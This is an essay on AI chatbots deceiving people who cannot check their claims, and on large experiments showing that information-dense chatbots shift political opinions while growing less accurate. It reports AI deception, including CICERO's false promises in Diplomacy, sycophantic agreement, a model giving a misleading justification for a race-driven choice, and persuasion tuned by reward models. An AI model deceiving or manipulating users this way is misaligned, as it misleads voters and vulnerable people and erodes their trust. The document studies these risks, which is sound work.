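# AI deception of people who cannot check what they are told, and the threat to democracy

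## What counts as deception, and who is unable to check

AI deception occurs when an AI system, or someone using one, creates false beliefs in people for some purpose other than informing them. Concern about it has grown with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write fluent answers on almost any subject. A large part of the world now asks them questions. OpenAI alone has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Many of these people have a limited capacity to investigate, meaning that they lack the time, skill, language, money or access to find out whether a claim is true. If enough of them come to believe false things about their savings or voting, this could harm markets and elections as well as the people themselves.

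### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model takes the text so far, calculates which word is likely to come next, adds a word, and repeats. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) describes for policymakers the stages in which a model acquires this ability. In pre-training, developers have the model predict missing or following words in billions or trillions of examples of text, mostly from the internet. The model learns grammar, facts and styles of argument this way, but it also learns common mistakes, because text that repeats a myth is as useful for practising prediction as text that corrects it.

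In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model further on a smaller, more selective set of material, and often on scores that people or other models give its replies. This turns a predictor of internet text into a model that answers politely, declines some requests and stays on topic. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from model size alone.

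A business or campaign that offers a chatbot to the public, called the operator, adds its own instructions. The model receives them before the user's first message, and the user does not normally see them. They may set a tone, forbid a topic or give the model a goal. A change in the operator's instructions, the user's question, the earlier messages or any web pages fetched by a search tool can change the model's reply. The user may be unable to tell from the reply alone whether a sentence rests on a good source or merely sounds right.

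A 78-year-old pensioner, for example, might live alone in a small town that votes next week on a ballot measure to borrow money for a new water plant and repay it through the property tax. She asks a chatbot whether the measure would raise her tax bill. The same afternoon, a friendly caller tells her that a thief is emptying her bank account and that she must move her savings at once.

### Deception with and without intent

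Philosophers usually define deception as intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The dictionary definition requires only causing a false belief, so someone who passes on an honest mistake also counts as a deceiver. If Steffi sincerely but wrongly tells Paul that there is no philosophy talk on Friday, many philosophers would say that she misled him but did not deceive him.

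The traditional definition is hard to apply to a chatbot, since nobody has settled whether a language model has beliefs or intentions. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) therefore drops the requirement of intent and defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The false beliefs must form a regular pattern, and the pattern must make sense as a way of promoting something besides accuracy, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. This definition suits the present question because the pensioner ends up with the same false belief about her tax bill whether or not the chatbot has beliefs or intentions.

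One objection is that a system without purposes cannot really deceive. Park and colleagues offer several replies. Many philosophers hold that a state counts as a belief or a goal because of the role it plays in producing behaviour. On that view some current systems may have both, though stricter theories also require a particular kind of inner representation. If a model only plays roles, as Murray Shanahan and co-authors have proposed, it can still play a deceptive one. If it is a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together without understanding, as Emily Bender and co-authors have argued, some of its output still leaves readers with true beliefs and some with false ones, and an observer can test which. This last reply seems the best because it does not depend on any theory of mind.

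Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, warn that a definition of deception that avoids intent and other mental terms may no longer separate random falsehoods from falsehoods that respond to rewards or instructions. They reserve the term "strategic deception" for a system that can produce the truth but selectively produces something false when an instruction or incentive favours it. Park and colleagues' requirement of a pattern recovers much of this distinction, but some cases remain unclear. They count imitation as a form of deception, as when a model repeats the popular belief that cracking one's knuckles leads to arthritis. The error is regular, and training did reward likeness to human text over truth, but one could fairly call it a mistake copied from people. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) also leaves intent aside, but it requires that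 the false belief lead the receiver to act in a way that benefits the system, which would probably exclude the knuckle answer.

Some philosophers usefully argue that a person also deceives by keeping someone in a false belief that she would otherwise have given up. Suppose the pensioner already thinks, wrongly, that the measure abolishes her discount for the over-seventies, and the chatbot agrees because its training favoured agreement. The chatbot has not given her a new false belief, but she now has less reason to check the one she has.

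### Lies, palters, manipulation and error

On the traditional account, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the listener to believe. The caller who claims to work for the pensioner's bank is lying. But a lie does not always deceive. In a Jean-Paul Sartre story retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this to be false, but the comrade happens to be there, so the prisoner has lied without deceiving anyone about where the man is.

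Paltering is the reverse, misleading someone with statements that are each true. Suppose the pensioner's chatbot belongs to the campaign for the water plant, and answers that the measure creates no new income tax. That is correct, but it leaves her thinking that she will pay nothing, when the property tax will rise. Accurate numbers can mislead in the same way. Brown and de Barra (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication*, point out that the same data on breast screening can appear as a 25% cut in the risk of dying from the disease or as one fewer death per thousand women. Both figures are accurate, but the first sounds far more impressive. Health agencies presumably mean well when they choose it. *When intents to educate can misinform* calls such cases inadvertent paltering, where the speaker neither wishes to deceive nor notices that the words mislead. It is hard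 to know what wishing or noticing would mean for a language model, but one can still ask whether its omissions all favour the same side.

Persuasion, the broadest of these terms, covers any change of belief or attitude through communication, honest or not. If a neighbour shows the pensioner the county's own cost estimate and she changes her vote, he has persuaded her, and she can go over his reasons afterwards. Chatbots can persuade people too. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with six leading models. They found that the resulting shifts in opinion were positively correlated with those from earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens study an issue and debate it with one another. This is some evidence that a chatbot with no side to argue can move people in roughly the direction that informed discussion does,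 although the conversations, unlike the polls, did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

Manipulation works on a person by bypassing or exploiting her reasoning instead of informing it. Philosophers disagree about what all cases of manipulation have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most theories into those that treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. It also notes that guilt trips and nagging are hard to miss, which is a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. Manipulation need not involve a falsehood either. A campaign chatbot that learns a pensioner is afraid of losing her house, and returns to that fear in every message, manipulates her even if each sentence is accurate. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat deception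 as a special case of manipulation and argue that the process itself is wrong, so an attempt to get round someone's judgement wrongs her even when it fails. Deception, by contrast, succeeds only if the other person ends up with the false belief. The distinction between attempt and effect matters in practice, because in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India, they found that how often a model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how far it changed people's minds.

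The remaining category is honest error. *The impact of AI hallucination on the chatbot service quality in e-commerce* gives the example of a shop's chatbot that assures a customer an expired discount coupon still works, because the merchant never updated the file the chatbot draws on. "Hallucination" is the usual name for such confident output that has no basis in fact. All these terms also depend on someone being able to say what is true, and sometimes nobody can yet. Any answer about whether the water plant will come in on budget is a forecast, and a confident one claims more than anyone knows.

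### Where a false answer comes from

A chatbot may give a false answer for different reasons, which call for different remedies. In the simplest case, a person directs the model to mislead. A fraudster has it write the script for a fake bank call, or a campaign instructs its chatbot never to mention the property tax. This meets the philosophers' requirement of intent, because the person intends to mislead and uses the model to do it. The traditional definition already allows for lying to people through a machine, such as by entering false answers at a bank's cash machine.

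A model can also mislead without anyone asking it for a falsehood, because of how its developers trained it. Park and colleagues concentrate on this case, which they call learned deception. One of their examples is CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy* and trained to be largely honest. Playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany to move against England, and then promised England its protection. Meta had also trained it to win, which made false promises useful. Similarly, a chatbot rewarded in training for pleasing replies may tell the pensioner what she seems to hope for.

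Sometimes a model is wrong only because its data are old or it has filled a gap with something plausible, and the mistake serves no one in particular.

Real cases mix these. An operator may give a model a goal, such as winning votes for the water plant, and leave the means to the model without requesting any false statements. In one condition of their experiments, Akbulut and colleagues told the model to use specific manipulative techniques in pursuit of a hidden goal. In another, they gave it the hidden goal but told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. An operator who leaves out that last instruction has not ordered deception, but could foresee that the model might deceive people.

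A user also usually cannot tell from a false answer what caused it. The same study of shopping chatbots describes one that says a sunscreen contains a "nano-repair" technology when it does not. The study attributes this to missing product data, which would make it a simple error. If the chatbot's false claims repeatedly favoured the sale, they would look like a result of its training or instructions. Telling these two explanations apart takes hundreds of conversations, so a customer cannot do it from one.

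### Why people cannot check

A careful answer about a ballot measure may contain a dozen claims, and even a legal expert will not have the time or attention to check them all. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) observes that organisations maintain audit functions, which an individual asking about a medication, a contract or a tax obligation usually lacks. Individuals can compare an answer with a source they trust, ask a different chatbot or consult a knowledgeable acquaintance, and *Alignment Debt* (2025) treats the time and mental effort this takes as a burden of using AI. Many seem not to check. Among the Reddit posts about AI legal advice in *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), only 17.3% report an independent check of what the AI produced, while 13.1% involve invented or incorrect law or citations. The first figure probably understates checking, as people may verify something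 and not mention it. However, the sample includes only people who cared enough to write about their case in public, and excludes those who relied on a chatbot in private.

Habit makes the shortage of attention worse. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools encourages it. Distrusting everything is not a solution, because people also lose out when they reject sound advice or hang up on a genuine call from their bank.

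Other limits affect particular groups. Someone with little schooling may not know that a county publishes cost estimates, or how to read one. Park and colleagues mention a finding that models gave more inaccurate answers to users who seemed less educated, so the people least able to catch errors may get more of them. Official documents are harder to read in a second language, and a user who switches to her first language may get worse answers from the chatbot, because models underperform in languages that are less common in their training data. *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations*, a review of robotic coaching for older adults, describes the risk that people with neurocognitive disorders misjudge what is behind a device, for instance by supposing that a real physician reads the messages they send to a medical chatbot. Someone who believes a doctor has already checked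 the answers has no reason to check them herself.

Poverty limits checking in more obvious ways, because people may be unable to afford a lawyer, a newspaper subscription, or an afternoon off work to visit an office. In a town without a local newspaper, nobody else has done the checking for them. The pensioner, who could once have read a reporter's account of the water plant, would now have to attend the council meeting herself.

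*Evaluating AI-Enabled deception vulnerability amongst Sub-Saharan-Africa migrants* (2026) links more effort to verify information with lower vulnerability to scams, and presents verification as a skill people can learn. But this link is a correlation. Migrants who check more may also have more schooling, more money or more reliable friends, which a course in checking would not give them.

Finally, outsiders cannot check some claims, however educated or rich they are. The pensioner cannot see which instructions the campaign gave its chatbot, or what the chatbot's developers rewarded in training. Experts without access to the company's systems often cannot see these things either. Asking the chatbot to explain itself does not solve this problem. Park and colleagues describe a model that had to predict who had committed a crime. It gave an elaborate justification for its choice of suspect,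 but measurements showed that the choice was driven by race.

Whether someone can check a claim depends on both the person and the claim. A pharmacist can check an answer about a drug but may be unable to check one about a lease. Of the two things the pensioner heard that day, the alarming one is much easier to check, because the bank's real number is on the back of her card. To check the answer about the water plant, she would have to read the text of the measure, the county's tax tables and the rules for her discount, and she still would not know why the chatbot had left something out.

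## What it costs to check a claim and to make one

Whether it is worthwhile for the pensioner to check the caller's story or the chatbot's answer depends on what she could lose as well as on the effort. A simple rule is to check a claim when the probability that it is false (p), times the loss from believing it if it is false (L), exceeds the cost of checking in time, effort, delay and money (c), or p × L > c. The rule assumes that a check always gives the right answer. A check that exposes only half of all false claims is worth half as much, because it prevents only half of the expected loss.

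### When a check is worth making

Suppose a misleading answer would persuade the pensioner to vote for the measure, which would cost her $3,000 more over the years than the new plant is worth to her. (The figures in this and the other worked examples are illustrative.) Her mistake costs her that money only if her vote decides the result, and in a town of a few thousand voters the chance of that might be one in a thousand. If there is a 30% chance that the answer is misleading, her expected loss is 0.3 × 0.001 × $3,000, or 90 cents. Checking the answer would take an hour with the county's tax tables, and an hour of her time is worth more than 90 cents to her.

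The economist Anthony Downs made this argument about voters in 1957. It is usually called rational ignorance, because each voter has good reason to stay uninformed, although all of them would be better off if they knew more. The argument depends on voters counting only their own losses. If 2,000 households would each lose $3,000, and the pensioner cares about her neighbours' money as much as her own, the expected loss rises from 90 cents to $1,800, which easily justifies an hour's work. Many people also follow politics out of duty or curiosity. But a voter who thinks mainly of her own budget has almost no incentive to check, however educated she is.

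As a bank customer she could lose far more. Suppose she has $30,000 in savings and sees a 10% chance that the caller is a fraud. Her expected loss from believing him is $3,000, while hanging up and ringing the number on her card takes ten minutes. The caller therefore tries to make checking look expensive by telling her that the thief is withdrawing money right now. If she thinks a ten-minute delay would lose her $5,000 if he is genuine, the expected cost of checking seems to be 0.9 × $5,000, or $4,500. Since that is more than $3,000, by the rule she should do as he says. In fact she would lose only ten minutes by calling the bank, but she cannot know that until she does. For other people, checking is hard even without such pressure, for instance if the bank's helpline has closed for the night or its staff do not speak their language.

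### How far an hour of checking goes

Suppose the chatbot makes 22 factual claims about the water plant in about nine minutes of conversation, and each takes three minutes to check. Checking them all takes 66 minutes, more than seven times as long as the conversation. Most people will check a few at best. If 30% of the claims are false, and the false ones are no harder to check than the true ones, then k checks find at least one false claim with probability 1 − 0.7^k. That is 30% for one check, 51% for two and 66% for three. Reaching 95% takes nine checks, or 27 minutes. Errors are harder to find when the chatbot is more accurate. If only 5% of its claims are false, three checks find an error about 14% of the time.

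Finding one false claim still does not show that the conclusion is wrong. The chatbot may get the age of the old plant wrong and be right about the tax. A conclusion can also be wrong when every claim is true, as with the answer that the measure creates no new income tax. The pensioner would need to know which claims the conclusion depends on and whether the chatbot has left anything out, which takes some understanding of local taxes.

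A person who finds a false claim learns something about its source. Suppose she thinks her chatbot is equally likely to be careful, with 5% of its claims false, or careless, with 30% false. If the first claim she checks is false, the probability that the chatbot is careless rises from 50% to 86%. If she checks three claims and all are true, it falls only to 29%. Finding a few claims true is weak evidence that the rest of an answer is sound.

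She could also ignore the 22 claims and ask the county assessor what her bill would be. When a good source for the conclusion exists, checking takes less than the 66 minutes. Asking a second chatbot takes even less effort, but Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, argues that this only moves the problem, because someone must still decide whether to accept the second answer. That seems too strong if the two chatbots tend to make different mistakes, since their agreement is then some evidence that the answer is right. But chatbots trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes, and a user cannot easily tell whether they do.

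Some claims remain hard to check even after waiting. Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can inspect search goods, such as clothes, before paying, but can judge experience goods, such as wine, only after buying them (Dulleck et al., *The Economics of Credence Goods*). *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even afterwards. With car repair, for example, the owner can tell that the car runs, but often not whether it needed the new part, and the mechanic who diagnosed the problem also profits from the repair.

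A chatbot's answer about the pensioner's tax bill is like an experience good, because she can check it when the bill arrives, though only after the vote. Its answer about whether the town needed a new plant is closer to a credence good. If the measure passes, she will never see how the old plant would have held up. Because nothing she experiences later will expose such errors, she may go on trusting a chatbot that often makes them.

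### What an attempt at deception costs

Similarly, an attempt to deceive pays when the success rate times the gain exceeds the cost per attempt. Suppose a successful fraud brings in $1,000 and each attempt takes $20 of labour. The fraudster breaks even if one in 50 attempts succeeds. If a language model cuts the cost to $0.20 per attempt, he breaks even at one in 5,000.

Lower costs also change who is worth deceiving. At $20 an attempt, people with only $50 to lose are unattractive targets, because a fraudster would have to succeed 40% of the time to break even. At $0.20 an attempt, the break-even rate is 0.4%. People with little money have had some protection because they weren't worth a fraudster's time, and cheap automation reduces that protection.

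Checking by potential victims becomes a weaker deterrent for the same reason. Suppose 2% of attempts succeed, and then half of the people who would have fallen for the story start to check it. The success rate drops to 1%, and each attempt brings in $10 on average. An attempt that costs $20 now loses money, but one that costs $0.20 is still profitable, and would be even if 98% of those people checked.

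Punishment can restore some of the cost of deception. A one in 10,000 chance of a $50,000 fine would add $5 to the fraudster's expected cost per attempt and return his break-even rate to about 0.5%. Honest speakers also benefit from cheap text. A county office, for example, could use the same model to answer residents' questions, but it has to check the answers before publishing them, a step a deceiver can skip.

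### Default trust and vigilance

People usually decide whether to believe something without calculating the expected loss from being wrong. According to truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine set out in 2014, they presume that others are honest without considering the alternative. They become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as an apparent motive to lie, a contradiction or a warning from a third party. They then look for evidence, and if they do not find enough, they may go back to believing. *Lie–truth judgments*, by Levine and Street, explains that under the theory this habit is adaptive, because people gain more from communicating efficiently than from catching lies as they happen.

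The habit works well only while most messages are honest. A listener who believes 90% of what she hears, whether it is true or false, judges 86% of messages correctly if 95% of them are honest, but only half correctly if half are honest. Watching the speaker more closely would not help much, since people in experiments tell lies from truths only about 54% of the time. Outside the laboratory, most lies come to light later, through a confession or conflicting evidence. Levine and Street also describe a rival account, in which people adapt to whatever information is available and reason roughly as a statistician would. The two accounts predict much the same behaviour, and under both, a pensioner who does not know that the campaign runs the chatbot has little reason to suspect it.

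In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) doubt that people begin with blind trust, because people could not notice a reason for suspicion unless they were already watching for one. They propose that people have a set of mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation, which they call epistemic vigilance. They compare it to walking through a crowd, where people trust one another not to collide but keep half an eye on everyone's path. Listeners can be vigilant towards the source, by assessing whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and towards the content, by assessing whether a claim fits their other beliefs. For example, someone who thinks that Gil is a doctor and then hears that he is 22 will notice that one of these is probably wrong.

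An experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues seemed to show that people accept a statement before they assess it. Participants read statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When they were distracted during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues answer that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. In later experiments with statements whose falsity would matter more, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. This fits the listener's rule and suggests that a voter with 90 cents at stake will not be very vigilant.

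Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote *Epistemic Vigilance*, has since argued that people are hard to influence. He points out that flyers and automated calls have almost no net effect on presidential elections, and that Nazi propaganda largely failed to win Germans over. He thinks people more often reject valuable messages, such as the evidence for vaccination, than accept false ones. They consider whether the speaker is likely to know, has their interests at heart and can be held accountable. If he is right, AI-written falsehoods may meet the same resistance as earlier propaganda.

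Kubsch accepts this for human speakers but argues that it does not apply to chatbots. A person who speaks confidently risks her reputation if she is wrong, and listeners can ask what she stands to gain. A language model writes confidently because readers prefer confident answers, and it has no reputation to lose if a particular claim is wrong. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) likewise argues that vigilance is much less effective with systems whose workings are hidden, and that a chatbot's cooperative tone may lower vigilance further.

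This leaves the user with the content, which she can judge only against what she already knows. Kubsch gives the example of a student who asks why a ball bounces a little lower each time. She may easily reject the answer that each bounce uses up energy, because she has learned that energy is conserved. Another wrong answer cites the work-energy theorem and attributes the loss to gravity. She may sense that this is not quite right but accept it because it sounds expert.

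The reply to Mercier is plausible but incomplete. The company behind a chatbot has a reputation to lose, and users learn from the errors they notice. But the company's general record is weak evidence about any one answer, and users often miss errors on subjects they do not know. Kubsch's argument is also mainly theoretical. He acknowledges that vigilance has not been tested as a measurable disposition, especially when the AI is confidently wrong.

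In real conversations, many chatbot answers give the user little to check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 exchanges in which a chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied. An automated search found that 31.9% of the answers invoked research, experts or some other authority, while 1.33% contained a web address. The first figure is probably too high, because about a third of the matches in a small hand-checked sample were mistaken. Even after correcting for that, answers that invoked an authority outnumbered those with a web address by about 16 to 1, although the saved records may have lost some links.

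Users asked the chatbot to support its answer, or disputed it, in 28.7% of these exchanges. This figure excludes any checking done elsewhere and includes cases where users only asked whether the chatbot was sure. The rate varied between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five such exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers.

### What users do after noticing a false answer

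Zhan, Xu and colleagues, in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States, all of whom had received answers they considered deceptive. "Banal" deception means that people form false beliefs through ordinary use of a technology, without the machine intending anything. The most common complaint was oversimplified answers, reported by 118 participants, and 36 reported fabricated stories. Only 8.64% said that they always checked ChatGPT's answers, and 44.09% checked occasionally. After a deceptive answer, 54.1% went on using ChatGPT as before, 38.6% used it less and 7.3% stopped. Continuing can be reasonable, since a tool that is sometimes wrong can still save time on tasks where mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot.

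The researchers also interviewed 12 participants in early 2024. Nine said they decided whether to check an answer in detail by how much it mattered, which is close to the listener's rule. One lecturer began checking only after she first caught ChatGPT making a mistake, as truth-default theory would predict. A marketing manager asked for a list of leading figures in her industry and got a mix of real and invented names. Several interviewees found such partly correct answers especially hard to judge. A solicitor said he checked almost every response in detail, but admitted that on unfamiliar subjects he felt "incompetent" and would take the answer "as the truth".

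None of the 12 had suffered serious consequences, but the study probably gives too favourable a picture of users in general. Zhan and colleagues chose people in two English-speaking countries with high digital literacy, and only five of the 220 were 65 or older. Their sample also excluded anyone who had believed a false answer and never found out.

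## Changing political opinions through the volume of claims

If the pensioner can check only a few of a chatbot's claims about the water plant, the campaign behind the chatbot may gain by having it make many. Several large experiments since 2025 suggest that this would work, because language models usually changed political opinions most when they made the most factual claims. In the largest experiment, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

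### The largest experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. They collected 76,977 responses, which, according to the published summary, came from 42,357 people. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100 and then discussed it by text with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular side. Participants could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, but stayed for seven on average, which took nine minutes. They then rated the statement again. The experiments covered 707 political positions, balanced between left and right.

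The persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion afterwards between the people a model tried to persuade and a control group that had no such conversation. If the control group averages 50 and the persuasion group averages 60, the effect is ten percentage points. People were randomly assigned to the groups, so a difference this large is unlikely to have another cause. The average does not show how the change was spread across the group. Ten points could mean that everyone moved by about ten points, or that a fifth of the group moved by 50 and the rest did not move.

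Across all the versions tested, the average effect was 9.4 points. A 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more than the message did. All 19 models are now old, so their individual scores are less useful than the comparisons between them, which indicate what makes a model persuasive.

### Model size, training and the choice of replies

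Larger models were more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for the first stage of a model's training was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. If that trend continued, a model trained with a hundred times as much computing power as the largest in the experiment would score about 3.2 points higher than that model.

Post-training affected persuasiveness at least as much as model size did. OpenAI released two versions of GPT-4o, in August 2024 and March 2025, that were probably the same size, but in a direct comparison the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive. OpenAI has not published everything it changed, so nobody outside the company can say which change was responsible. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness.

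They also trained models specifically to persuade. Their more successful method used a reward model, which scores possible replies. To build it, they took 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone and they knew how far that person's opinion had moved. They used these to train another copy of GPT-4o to predict, from the conversation so far, how persuasive the whole conversation would be. Each time a new participant wrote a message, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies (20 in the third experiment), and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. If the pensioner wrote that she was worried about her bill, the drafts might include a reassurance, a story about another town and a list of figures, and she would see whichever one the reward model predicted would move her most.

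Suppose the persuasiveness of the drafts follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. The best of 12 drafts is then on average 1.63s better than a typical one, and the best of 20 is 1.87s better, so writing many more drafts adds little. The reward model is not always right. If its scores have a correlation of r with true persuasiveness, the expected gain per reply with 12 drafts is r × 1.63 × s, which is small when the drafts are all alike. This may be why the method added 2.32 points to the two open models in the study, whose weights anyone can download, but only 0.63 points to models that companies had already refined. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the companies' models produce more uniform replies.

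The method raised the persuasive effect of the smaller open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive chatbots and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. This is partly right, since a model of this size can run on a good laptop. But the reward model that chose its replies was a version of GPT-4o, which cannot run on one, and training it took tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. A small group would need someone else to have done that work. A simpler method, training the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, had no significant effect on persuasion.

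### Facts, stories and the number of claims

In each conversation the model received one of eight instructions on how to argue. The basic one said only to be as persuasive as possible, and produced an effect of 8.34 points. An instruction to present many facts and much evidence produced the largest effect, 10.60 points. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views at length. The researchers caution that a machine may be bad at these techniques because people may not believe in its empathy.

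The researchers then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, which they call information density. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion. At that rate, seven or eight more claims would account for all of the advantage of the instruction to use facts. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under that instruction and fewer than ten under the others. Across all versions of the experiment, information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects, and 75% among models that companies had post-trained.

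These figures do not prove that the claims caused the persuasion. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, but not the number of claims, and a model told to use facts may also change its tone or choose different arguments. The correlation between density and persuasion across instructions was 0.77, but with only eight instructions the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99.

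*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a direct test by comparing newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with several kinds of human persuader. Among these were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words in under a second.

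The researchers then limited the models to roughly the debaters' speed and length. The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had since practised against them. The limit also made people enjoy the conversations less and feel less understood, but the largest drops were in how strong they found the arguments and how much they felt they had learned. This suggests that the loss of information mattered most.

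It is still unclear why making more claims persuades people. Each claim may persuade them a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a listener cares about. People may also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. This last possibility would be the worst for people who cannot check the claims, because a long list would still impress them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

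### What happens to accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had a language model with web search rate 466,769 claims for accuracy from 0 to 100, and counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. To test the ratings, they had two professional fact-checkers assess 198 messages, and the fact-checkers' scores correlated with the model's at 0.84. By this measure, 81% of the claims were accurate.

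The more persuasive versions were usually less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment and 72% and 82% in another. The later version of GPT-4o was much more persuasive than the earlier one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by only about two points. Training them to imitate successful conversations made them about five points more accurate but no more persuasive.

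To estimate how far persuasion could go, the researchers used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations expected to be most persuasive, given the language model, instructions, training and personal data involved. These conversations shifted opinions by 15.9 points, and by about 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. They contained 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% overall. (The version in *Science* has 22.5 claims and 30.0%.) These averages imply that a participant in one of these conversations heard between six and seven false claims instead of about one, and about 15 accurate claims instead of about five, with no easy way of telling them apart.

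Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues think the falsehoods were more likely a by-product of making many claims than the cause of the extra persuasion, although an invented statistic can be more striking than a real one. They suggest that a model that has to produce 25 facts about a housing policy runs out of facts it can state reliably and fills the gap with plausible errors, while the number of claims is what persuades people. As evidence, they report that telling the larger Llama model to use fabricated information raised its share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points but made it no more persuasive. And when they compared versions that made the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were not more persuasive.

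The first test is weak because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or half a claim in a conversation with 20 claims. At 0.30 points of persuasion per claim, that would have added only about 0.15 points even if false claims were twice as persuasive as true ones, which is too little for the experiment to detect. The second piece of evidence is better, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues later found something similar. In their data, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

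So falsehoods seem to persuade about as well as truths. If that is right, a campaign can deceive many voters without asking for any lies, by telling a chatbot to persuade people with facts. This is deception in the sense that does not require intent. And if falsehoods have no advantage, a more accurate chatbot could be just as persuasive, provided it can find enough true claims for its side. But it could still do harm. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told AIhub that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

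### Elections in three countries

Most of the 707 positions concerned policy. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek et al., 2025) tested whether chatbots could also change people's views of candidates shortly before real elections. In the United States, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The model had instructions to be polite and factual, and the participants knew it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

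*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations moved support towards the model's candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Conversations about policy were more persuasive than those about personality.

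In Massachusetts, a similar experiment on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs produced effects of more than ten points. People probably had firmer views about Trump than about psychedelics. If so, a vote on a water plant, which few residents have thought much about, would be closer to the Massachusetts case.

Lin and colleagues repeated the candidate experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In all three countries they also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table compares people whose model argued for one candidate with people whose model argued for the rival.

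| Election | Candidate | Difference in share choosing the candidate (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

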